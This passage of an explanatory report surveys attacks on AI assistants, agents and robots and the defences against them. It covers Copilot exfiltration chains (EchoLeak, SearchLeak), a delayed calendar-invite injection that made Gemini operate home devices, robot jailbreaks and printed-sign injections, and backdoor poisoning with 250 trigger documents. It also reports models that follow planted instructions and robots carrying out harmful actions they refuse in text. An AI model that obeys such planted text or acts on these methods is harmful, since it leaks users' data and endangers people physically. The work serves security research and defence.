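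Aim and Willison disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which untrusted text directs a model to trusted data. Ravia argues that a precise name helps engineers build precise defenses, as happened with an older family of memory errors. Willison (2025) replies that prompt injection has always worked this way. His list of similar attacks covers more than a dozen products and goes back to April 2023.

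Willison is right about the mechanism. Aim's better claim is that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could steal only certain kinds of data, while EchoLeak had neither limit. Aim sells a product that detects scope violations, so it has a reason to present them as a separate problem.

### SearchLeak: a similar exit a year later

In June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another way to steal data through Copilot despite Microsoft's earlier repairs. The attack linked three weaknesses and targeted Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files.

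The first was in how the search page handled links. A link to the page could include a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. An attacker could put instructions in such a link and send it to an employee. Software that blocks suspicious links would probably let it through because it led to a genuine Microsoft site. When the employee clicked, Copilot searched their mailbox and wrote what it found into the address of an image.

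The second weakness was that a Microsoft safeguard ran too late. It turned any image code in an answer into harmless plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

The last weakness closely resembled the final step of EchoLeak a year earlier, except that the request went through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, instead of Teams. Copilot's content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing had an image search feature that fetched any address it received. Bing's address was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia had published in 2025, so anyone checking that list for services that relay requests could have found the problem then.

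SearchLeak shows that Microsoft had fixed the route EchoLeak used without removing every other route of the same type. It does not show that the original repair failed, because it needed a click and its instructions arrived in a link instead of an email. Varonis had already used the link trick against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt. It later broke into the consumer version again, with an attack called CoSnitch. UNU, the United Nations University, reports that the researchers kept asking Copilot why it had blocked an action until its answers revealed how to get around the block.

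The severity scores for SearchLeak are hard to compare with EchoLeak's. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives SearchLeak a medium score of 6.5 but rates it critical on the company's own scale. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* explains that Microsoft lowered the score because the victim had to click, whereas the NVD assumed no click and gave it 7.5. Microsoft also rated the scope as unchanged this time, although both attacks took company data out through another Microsoft service. If Microsoft had rated the scope as changed, SearchLeak would have scored 7.4.

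Requiring a click gives little protection, because employees click on links to Microsoft sites all day. The demonstration took only the subject line of an email, but subject lines often contain login codes. Varonis recommends making output safe before the browser displays it and checking whether any approved sites fetch web addresses on request. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it published its advisory on June 4, and it reported no exploitation.

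### How often criminals use prompt injection

Researchers discovered all of these flaws, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of them. In August 2025, Google described real prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare". The case study by Reddy and Gujral calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning an attack on a real product, but doesn't identify any victims.

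*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. This is a reason to expect attacks, but it is much weaker evidence than a confirmed theft.

A month earlier, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four research teams that had broken AI agents in about ten days. One team, from Manifold Security, found that any other extension in a user's browser could fake a click on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's email, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking. These were also demonstrations, so they show how easily agents can be broken but not how often criminals do it. The attack on Claude for Chrome also relied on an ordinary programming mistake, the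 software's failure to check that the click was real.

There may have been more attacks than the public record shows. A company that loses a file this way may see only an odd answer and a broken image, and never connect them to the theft. But criminals also have easier options. The thieves who took Dragos's planted keys could use them immediately, without spending three months studying an AI assistant. Prompt injection will become more attractive to criminals as the tools improve and as companies give agents access to more valuable things.

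## A calendar invitation that made Google's Gemini operate a home

EchoLeak could only move information, but when an assistant controls a building's heating and windows, planted text can operate those too. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this with Google's Gemini in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They sent invitations containing planted text to a Google Calendar, asked Gemini about the week's events, and thanked it for the answer. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that the lights in a Tel Aviv apartment went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up, and a boiler switched on.

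The researchers attacked only their own accounts. They believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences. Their paper describes windows opening and lights turning on, which differs slightly from Wired's account. An open window is more serious than a raised shutter because it lets someone in rather than just exposing the room.

### Why the attack waited for "thanks"

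Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, plans each task and calls on specialized agents for the calendar, Google Home devices or the phone's apps. To prevent text planted in one service from operating another, Google kept each agent's context private and let only the orchestrator start a different agent. But the calendar agent has to report the events it finds, including their titles.

The attack took four steps:

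1. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its title. The title imitated the end of the event list, so that the rest looked like a new request from the user.
2. The user asked Gemini about the week's events. The calendar agent passed the titles to the orchestrator, and the instructions went with them.
3. The instructions told Gemini to wait, and to operate a device when the user next said something like "thanks". Gemini listed the events as usual.
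4. The user thanked Gemini. The orchestrator processed the whole conversation again, including the instructions, and called the Google Home agent.

The wait was necessary because of a check that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had found in late 2023. *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that Gemini would not open a user's private files in the same turn that it read outside text. Rehberger sent an email telling Gemini to find a document about cats when the user made another request. Gemini summarized the email without opening the files, then fetched the document on the next turn. The check covered only outside text read in the current turn, so it did not stop Gemini from following the earlier email, which was still in the conversation.

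A stricter check could treat the rest of a conversation as untrusted once Gemini has read a stranger's text. But then someone who asked about their email would need to give an extra confirmation before Gemini could turn on a lamp later in that conversation.

Rehberger told Google about the problem in November 2023. He thought the damage was limited at the time but warned that it would be high if Gemini gained tools that could change things. The trick still worked in February 2025, when Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks, and by then Gemini could control homes. The invitation also stays in the calendar after the first attack, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that it can take effect again when the user asks about events, though not reliably.

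Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of their attacks also worked through email subjects or document titles. This only partly answers him, because the paper describes attacks on home devices only through invitations. But a setting that admits only known senders would not keep out a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whom the paper includes among the likely attackers.

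### Fourteen threats, sorted by harm

The paper analyzes 14 threats and describes all of them as demonstrated, but the researchers took the disinformation case from Rehberger's earlier work, and they describe phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they had run. The table sorts the threats by the main kind of harm and gives the paper's risk ratings.

| Main harm | Threat | Risk rating | Estimate with defenses |
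|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Streaming live video of the user through Zoom | Critical | Medium |
| Privacy | Stealing email | Critical | Medium |
| Privacy | A worm that steals email and spreads to the user's contacts | Critical | Medium |
| Privacy | Stealing details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
| Privacy | Phishing for passwords or card numbers | Very high | Medium |
| Privacy | Finding the user's approximate location | High | Low |
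| Property and daily life | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Property and daily life | Downloading a file to the user's phone | Medium | Very low |
| Property and daily life | Promoting an investment | Medium | Very low |
| Safety and wellbeing | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| Safety and wellbeing | Switching on a boiler | High | Low |
| Safety and wellbeing | Switching lights | High | Low |
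| Safety and wellbeing | Abusing the user, including telling them to kill themselves | High | Low |
| Safety and wellbeing | Spreading disinformation | Low | Very low |

Opening a window could arguably go under any of the three, since it helps both a burglar and someone who wants to photograph the people inside.

### How the paper rates a threat

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rate each threat's likelihood and impact, then look up the combination in a chart. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. These are the scores for opening a window:

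| Factor | Without defenses | With the proposed defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone: 3 | A cluster of AI chips: 1 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate: 2 | An AI specialist: 1 |
| Opportunity | Any time: 3 | Any time: 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address: 2 | How the defenses work: 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day: 3 | Several months: 0 |
| User's part | An everyday request: 2 | An everyday request: 2 |
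| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one between 0.6 and 1.2 as "unlikely".

The researchers rate four kinds of impact and take the worst rating as the overall impact. For the window, they rate the financial impact as negligible, the operational impact as minor, the safety impact as severe and the privacy impact as critical, so the overall impact is critical. On the chart, a critical impact is a critical risk if it is "very likely" and a medium risk if it is "unlikely".

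The paper states that 73% of the threats carried a high to critical risk, but its list shows ten out of 14, or 71%. Counting the Zoom attack twice, once for each app it targeted, would give 73%. With the proposed defenses, the share falls to zero.

That improvement is an estimate, because the researchers did not test the defenses. It also depends on an attacker needing months to prepare. If an attacker needed only weeks, the preparation score would rise to 1 and the average to 1.33, which would make opening a window "moderately likely" and the risk high again.

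The name of the top category, "very likely", is misleading because the score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. Wen said no malicious hackers had exploited these flaws.

### Google's fixes and what they cost the user

After the researchers' report, Google sped up work on several defenses, described in its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Like Microsoft, Google uses classifiers to filter out planted instructions. This filtering sometimes makes Gemini refuse to answer. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, one malicious message may be enough to leave a request for an email summary unanswered. A stranger who can't hijack the assistant may therefore still be able to stop it from working.

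Google also surrounds outside content with reminders to stick to the user's task. This probably causes little more than a short delay for the user, but it only works if the model follows the reminders. Another defense removes suspicious links and blocks outside images, though it may also remove links the user wanted. When Gemini blocks something, it shows a notice, which takes some of the user's attention.

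Google told the researchers that Gemini would now require explicit approval for potentially risky operations, including controlling devices. This is the most important fix for a home, because it can stop an attack even when the classifier has missed it and the model has followed the attacker's instructions. But it also adds a step to legitimate requests, which is most annoying when someone is using Gemini by voice because their hands are full.

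### Why people approve without reading

Nearly every confirmation follows a request the user really made, so "yes" is nearly always the right answer. People get used to saying yes, and careful reading has no visible benefit until the rare occasion when something is wrong. The question may also come while they are driving or cooking. Even reading it may not help much, because "Open the window?" looks the same whether the request came from the user or from an invitation. Asking more often makes the problem worse, so confirmations are better saved for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo.

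Nassi and colleagues recognize that users can't be relied on to stop attacks. They suggest a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, but leave it out of their risk estimates because it puts the burden on the user. Yet three of the five defenses included in those estimates can end by asking the user for approval.

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, later showed how confirmation can fail. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), published by his employer, the security company SafeBreach, reports that Gemini by then refused the old delayed instructions every time. But Yair found he could get a user to say "yes" to an apparently harmless question, and Gemini's safeguards would treat the answer as permission to open a window.

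This restored most of the original attacks and made some longer-lasting ones possible. Yair got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. He reported the problem on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that better classifiers had blocked the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) notes that users had nothing to install because Google made the fix on its own servers.

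SafeBreach sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming results, but Google accepted this one as a real flaw. The result also casts doubt on the paper's estimates, which assumed that getting past good defenses would take an AI specialist several months and a cluster of chips. Yair got past Google's defenses by trial and error, about two months after the company announced them. Those defenses were not exactly the ones the paper proposed, so this isn't a direct test of the estimates.

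It would be safer for ordinary software to handle the confirmation outside the conversation. The software would display the question, name the device and show which message had led to the request, and the user would answer by pressing a button. This would make a false "yes" harder to obtain, although users could still press the button without reading the question.

### Tests of newer versions

Nobody seems to have published a test of the home-device attacks on a 2026 version of Gemini. Yair published his follow-up in June 2026, but he had tested the version from summer 2025.

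In January 2026, Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* reported the closest thing to a repeat, in which researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in a calendar invitation to extract private data. When the user asked whether they were free on a certain day, Gemini copied a summary of their private meetings into a new event that the attacker could see, then told the user that the time was free. Google blocked this attack too. It shows that invitations could still be used to hijack Gemini after the 2025 fixes, though not that anyone could still use one to open a window.

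Google no longer presents indirect prompt injection as a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Gavish, writing for the company, describes a central system that lets Google quickly change its rules on confirmations and on which tools Gemini can use one after another. He also says attacks now succeed less often, but gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the changes provide.

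### What a hijacked home could do

Switching on a domestic boiler is usually not very dangerous, because the boiler normally has its own thermostat and a separate safety cutoff that an assistant can't control. If both work, the likely result is a higher energy bill. An electric heater on a smart plug is more worrying, because someone may have left it against a curtain, which could catch fire. Turning the heating off could be worse than turning it on if the person at home is frail and the weather is freezing.

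Locks are better protected. Google states that the Gemini phone app can't unlock a door or complete a security action that needs a PIN, but it can operate heaters, thermostats, power outlets and shutters. Google describes these controls as "for convenience only" and warns people not to rely on them where a failure to start or stop could cause injury. The warning is sensible, but people can still connect a heater despite it.

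Device makers can also require an acknowledgement or a PIN before an action such as opening a door, as Google's guide *Secondary User Verification* explains. They choose which actions need one, so a motorized window may open without either.

Owners can also bypass these limits. On a forum run by the smart-home company Wyze, a user named Joe complained in *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks* that he could no longer unlock his door from his car. A reply suggested an automation that would unlock the door whenever a spare smart plug turned on. In a home set up this way, anyone who made Gemini switch on the plug would also unlock the door, without a PIN.

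The most realistic danger to a single household is an attacker who knows the victim. An abusive former partner or a burglar might take advantage of an open window, but a stranger in another city would have little use for one.

An attacker can target many homes with little extra effort by sending more invitations. Burglars would still have to visit each house, but an attacker could raise electricity demand by switching on appliances in many homes at once. If 100,000 water heaters of 2 kilowatts each switched on together, they would add 200 megawatts, about the output of a small power station.

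The attack that Nassi and colleagues demonstrated would be a poor way to cause a sudden surge in electricity demand. Each heater would turn on only after its owner had asked Gemini about the calendar and then thanked it, so the extra demand would be spread over hours or days. Many homes would have no suitable device, and Google would notice thousands of similar invitations more easily than one. Scheduled actions could let an attacker turn the heaters on at the same time, which is a good reason for an assistant to apply stricter rules to them than to a single command.

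Google said in 2025 that its home platform had more than 750 million devices. Gemini controls only some of them, but those homes depend on the same service, so a flaw in that service could expose many homes at once.

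## Deceiving and taking over cars and robots

A hijacked car or robot can run into someone. An attacker can take control of one by altering what its sensors detect, by giving it instructions in ordinary language, or by breaking into its software, which doesn't require any attack on the AI.

### How small changes fool a model

An image-recognition model calculates a score for each possible label, such as "stop sign", and picks the label with the highest score. To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for the change to a picture that most increases the model's error without exceeding a size limit. If x is the picture, y is its correct label and L measures the model's error, the attacker looks for the change δ that

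maximizes L(x + δ, y), where no pixel changes by more than ε.

The limit ε keeps the change small enough for a person to overlook.

A very simple model shows how much a small change can achieve. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the model multiplies each pixel by a weight of 0.01 and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02, the score moves by

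10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

If some weights are negative, the attacker darkens those pixels and brightens the others, so that every change moves the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.02. With the standard formula for turning a score into a probability, a shift of 2, from +1 to −1, cuts the probability of "stop sign" from 73% to 27%. Real models are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly this way.

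An attacker on the street can't edit a car's camera images, so they have to alter the road sign itself in a way that works from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers therefore tend to make a large change to a small area, usually with stickers. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used this method to make object-detection software miss stop signs, with a reported success rate of 63.5%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's recognition system.

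### Tests on commercial cars

Most later research still used academic models, so it was unclear how well the attacks would work on cars sold to the public. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for a 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent cars. They set up stop signs and 25 mph signs with stickers on them on the roof of a parking structure, then drove toward the signs to see whether the cars would miss them.

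The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the research model used to design the stickers, trying each three times. Two combinations worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition on the same car, and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had succeeded 51.6% of the time on average when designed on one research model and tested on another.

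The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. Eykholt's attack had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car.

One reason for the poor results may be that cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could recognize it. If they have a 50% chance in each of five intervals, and the intervals are independent, their chance of working throughout is

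0.5⁵ = 3%.

A fake sign works if the car detects it even once. With the same 50% chance in each of the five intervals, it would succeed 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% of the time.

When the researchers applied this reasoning to Eykholt's attack on a research model, the attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because stickers that fool a car at one moment are more likely to fool it at the next.

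Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also recognized every sign, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. Map data can't explain the results either, because no map would have listed temporary signs on a rooftop. Since manufacturers keep their software secret, the researchers couldn't determine what else protected the cars.

The test may also have made the cars look safer than they are. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so these cars had many more chances to recognize it. The researchers also didn't test the cars with fake signs, which may be a bigger problem than hidden ones. On research models, they calculated that one attack had a 64% success rate at faking stop signs and 12% at hiding real ones.

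Stickers on a stop sign pose a greater risk when the car acts on signs by itself, because a driver who is paying attention can still see the sign.

### Robots that take orders in words

An LLM can control a robot by writing a plan or a short program that uses the robot's built-in movements, such as walking forward. Anyone who can talk to the robot can try a jailbreak. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues automated this with a program called RoboPAIR (*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, 2024). One LLM writes a request, the robot's LLM responds, and two more LLMs score the response, one for whether it does what the attacker wants and the other for whether the robot could carry it out. The first LLM uses the scores to improve its request, for up to ten rounds.

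The researchers tried seven harmful tasks, five times each, on three systems:

- a self-driving model from Nvidia, which only wrote driving plans for video clips
- a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, with GPT-4o as its planner
- the Go2, a commercial robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, which used GPT-3.5.

RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on each system. Plain requests had worked only nine times out of 105.

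A much simpler trick worked almost as well. After a robot refused a request, the researchers left out the harmful purpose and asked only for the movements, which worked 101 times out of 105. Walking forward and sitting down is harmless unless the robot is carrying a bomb, and a model that judges only the wording can't distinguish the two cases. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes automated jailbreaks like RoboPAIR as requiring a lot of computation and significant access to the model. The simpler trick requires only the ability to give the robot commands.

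These models are now old, but newer experiments have found similar weaknesses. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026), the safety checks of a robot that used GPT-4o blocked only two of 20 harmful instructions. The robot completed 12 of the remaining 18 and failed to complete the other six.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested much newer models and made almost no attempt to trick them. The five tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup, and stabbing a doll. Six models refused 72% of such requests in text, but refused in only 18% of 612 trials where they positioned a real robot's grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused in the robot trials.

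Part of the problem was that models misidentified objects. Two OpenAI models, for instance, described the doll as a bag. But telling the models what the objects were made no real difference in a simulation, where they still refused only 18% of the time. Given the same information, they had refused 84% of the time when asked only to describe what they would do as the robot's controller. This suggests that much of their training to refuse didn't carry over from describing an action to performing it. The study used only one wording for each of its five tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold for other requests.

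### Signs that robots obey

Many newer robots use a vision-language model, an LLM that also takes in images. Such a model can treat the text on a printed sign as an instruction, which makes the sign a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker only has to put the sign where the robot's camera can see it, whereas a jailbreak requires a way to give the robot commands.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed a method for designing these signs. An LLM first suggests short phrases, then another program searches for the combination of phrase and colors that works on the most pictures of a scene. The researchers placed a vehicle in front of a small robot car, so that the right decision was to stop, and added a printed sign telling it to proceed. They showed photos from the car's camera to two models. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 88% of cases with the sign on the other vehicle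 and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL, an open-weight model, did so in 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without one.

One response from GPT-4o mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed. In a separate simulation, a sign on a debris-covered roof diverted a drone from a safe landing site in 92% of runs.

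The choice of words mattered most. In drone-landing tests with GPT-4o, badly chosen words in optimized colors succeeded 6% of the time, well-chosen words in black and white 26%, and well-chosen words in optimized colors 73%. To prepare the attack, an attacker would need to query the same model many times and know the instructions its developer had given it.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended this kind of attack to ten models. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested printed notes without optimizing them. They showed three models photos of a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, with a note that named the wrong basket or claimed to come from the operator. They measured the models' plans without moving an arm, and the notes succeeded 27% of the time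 with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

Giving Gemini more detailed instructions made it more vulnerable to the notes. They succeeded 21% of the time when the user just asked Gemini to put a fruit in the blue basket, but 41% when the user spelled out all the sorting rules. Perhaps a note that adds a rule looks more like part of the task when the user has already listed several.

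### A Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let someone nearby take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids (IEEE Spectrum, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). As with the Jeep that researchers took over remotely in 2015, an attacker didn't need to deceive any AI.

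The robots use Bluetooth to let a new owner connect them to Wi-Fi. Unitree encrypted the Bluetooth messages, but every robot used the same keys, and Makris had published those keys in July. Anyone with the keys could pass the robot's identity check and send it a command disguised as Wi-Fi details, which the robot would run with full privileges. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) also found that the G1 sent data from its sensors to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator.

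The discoverers called the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them. The demonstration that Makris described only restarted a robot, so it doesn't prove that the flaw can spread this way. But because the robots share keys, an attacker wouldn't have to start again with each one.

The researchers contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying in July. On September 29, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated network, and said they would have to hack the robots to really secure them.

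NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports a later flaw that let attackers alter Unitree's software updates without the robots rejecting them, which undermines the usual way of fixing other flaws. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) described another Bluetooth flaw, in the G1 EDU, that gave a nearby attacker full control without a password. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed software release that fixed it. Unitree had become more responsive, though. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that the company paid a $5,000 reward for the findings.

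### Comparing the routes

The table compares the attacks. The success rates come from different tasks and models, so small differences between them mean little.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | How reliable it is | How many machines it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a traffic sign | Access to the sign | 2 of 30 combinations worked on commercial cars | Passing cars with a vulnerable system |
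| Jailbreak | A way to give the robot commands | 35 of 35 on each of three systems from 2024 | Usually one robot at a time |
| Printed instructions | A place in the camera's view | 5 to 29% for plain notes, 42 to 93% for optimized signs on a robot car | Passing machines that use a similar model |
| Bluetooth flaw | To be nearby, with the shared keys | High if the robot has the flaw | Any affected robot in range, and possibly others through it |

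The software flaw is the most worrying of these because it gives the attacker complete control and could spread. It is also the easiest to fix, since a manufacturer can correct the faulty code but has no comparable correction for a model's tendency to follow a sign. Attackers can also combine the routes. At a 2025 conference of the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented attacks on Unitree's humanoids that ranged from jailbreaking the AI to taking over the robot remotely.

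No injuries were reported in the main experiments. The researchers used dolls, simulations and an empty rooftop, so their results show what an attacker could do, not whether anyone has been hurt this way. An injury could be hard to trace to an attack. After a crash, investigators might not think to look for a sign that someone had since removed, or might blame the car's mistake on an ordinary software error.

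### Using several sensors

A car or robot can check its camera against other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and radar, which uses radio waves. In the robot-car experiment, either could have detected the vehicle ahead and triggered the brakes, regardless of the instruction on the sign.

Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. If two sensors each miss an obstacle 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both will miss it only 0.01% of the time. Two cameras that feed the same model don't provide this protection, because one deceptive sign can fool both. Attackers can deceive lidar too, but it is harder to fool lidar and a camera at the same time.

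Lidar and radar are much less useful for reading traffic signs. A car could compare what its camera sees with a map, but the map may be out of date. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading car brands that offered sign recognition. For 12 of them, they found no evidence that the feature used anything besides the camera.

Designers also have to decide what a car should do when its sensors disagree. Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but it lets an attacker halt the car by fooling only one sensor.

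### Checking instructions and plans

The simplest defense against printed instructions is to hide all text from the model. When Samarakoon and colleagues did this, every attack failed, but robots need to read text for tasks such as sorting labeled packages. Telling the model to ignore written instructions stopped 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model.

Ignoring text can also be dangerous. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm overlooked a real note warning that the paint on a toy was wet. It also refused a legitimate task because of words in a nearby artwork. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars need to understand the signs that road workers hold up, but can't verify the identity of everyone they meet on a public street.

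A reasonable compromise would be to let signs make a robot more cautious but never less. A stranger's sign could then make a car stop, but couldn't make it drive toward an obstacle. Pranksters could still stop the car, and road workers would need another way to wave it through.

Other safeguards check what the robot is about to do. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which uses an LLM to turn general safety rules into precise conditions for the current scene, then checks the robot's plan against them. This check might catch a dangerous plan whether it came from a jailbreak, a sign or a mistake. But if the LLM doesn't identify a can as pressurized, it may not produce a rule against heating it.

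Another method uses a control barrier function, a formula that keeps a robot from entering an unsafe area. In a simple version, the robot's maximum speed toward an object falls as the robot nears a safety margin around that object. The limit might be 0.5 meters per second when the robot is 0.5 meters from the margin, but only 0.1 meters per second at 0.1 meters. The robot never crosses the margin, provided that its sensors measure the distance correctly and its motors respond as expected.

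### Speed limits, force limits and an independent stop

Limiting speed reduces the harm from a collision even if every other safeguard has failed. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, so slowing a 50-kilogram robot from 2 meters per second to 1 cuts its energy from 100 joules to 25. People also have more time to get out of the way of a slower machine. Limiting how hard a robot can push can prevent it from crushing someone against a wall.

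Neither limit prevents every kind of harm. A robot can put a pressurized can on a burner slowly and gently, and even a weak push can cause injury if the robot is holding a knife. Designers therefore also need to restrict which tools a robot can pick up and where it can use them.

These limits should run on hardware that neither the AI nor the main computer can reprogram. Robey and colleagues made the Go2 turn off its own obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in front of it. An attacker with full control of a robot's main computer could likewise disable any safeguard that ran there.

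An emergency stop button that relies on the robot's main software may also do nothing once an attacker controls that software. The button is safer if it acts directly on the motors' power or brakes, much as protective systems in industrial plants work separately from the ordinary controls. Someone still has to be close enough to press it, unless a separate sensor can trigger the stop automatically.

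Cutting a robot's power isn't always safe. An arm may drop what it is holding, a humanoid may fall on someone, and a flying drone will crash. These machines need a safe way to stop, such as brakes that lock the arm in place or a separate controller that can land the drone.

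## Training data: planting hidden triggers and extracting private records

Data poisoning changes what a model learns during training, unlike planted emails and printed signs, which work on a finished model. Models also memorize some of their training data, so a stranger may be able to extract private records from them.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training includes fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Companies also fine-tune models for their own work. Outsiders can add to pretraining data most easily, since anyone can publish a web page.

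### The 250-document experiment

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran what was then the largest test of poisoned pretraining data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until a prompt contained the trigger, then produce gibberish.

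The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which depends on the probability p that the model gave to each of the n tokens it wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p)

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

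### Why a fixed number matters more than a percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Each model in the main comparison read about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, which comes to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The poison's share of that text was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

The table's last column shows how many poisoned documents an attacker would have needed if the poison had to make up the same share of every model's training text as it did for the smallest model.

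| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Earlier research often assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of this length. In this experiment, a bigger training set didn't dilute the poison, though a developer might reasonably have expected it to. One likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of that text does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

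The rule applies to hidden triggers but not to every kind of poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examined random corruption that makes a model worse overall, and found that the damage does depend on the share of corrupted text.

Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make that page longer.

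### Getting poison past the filters

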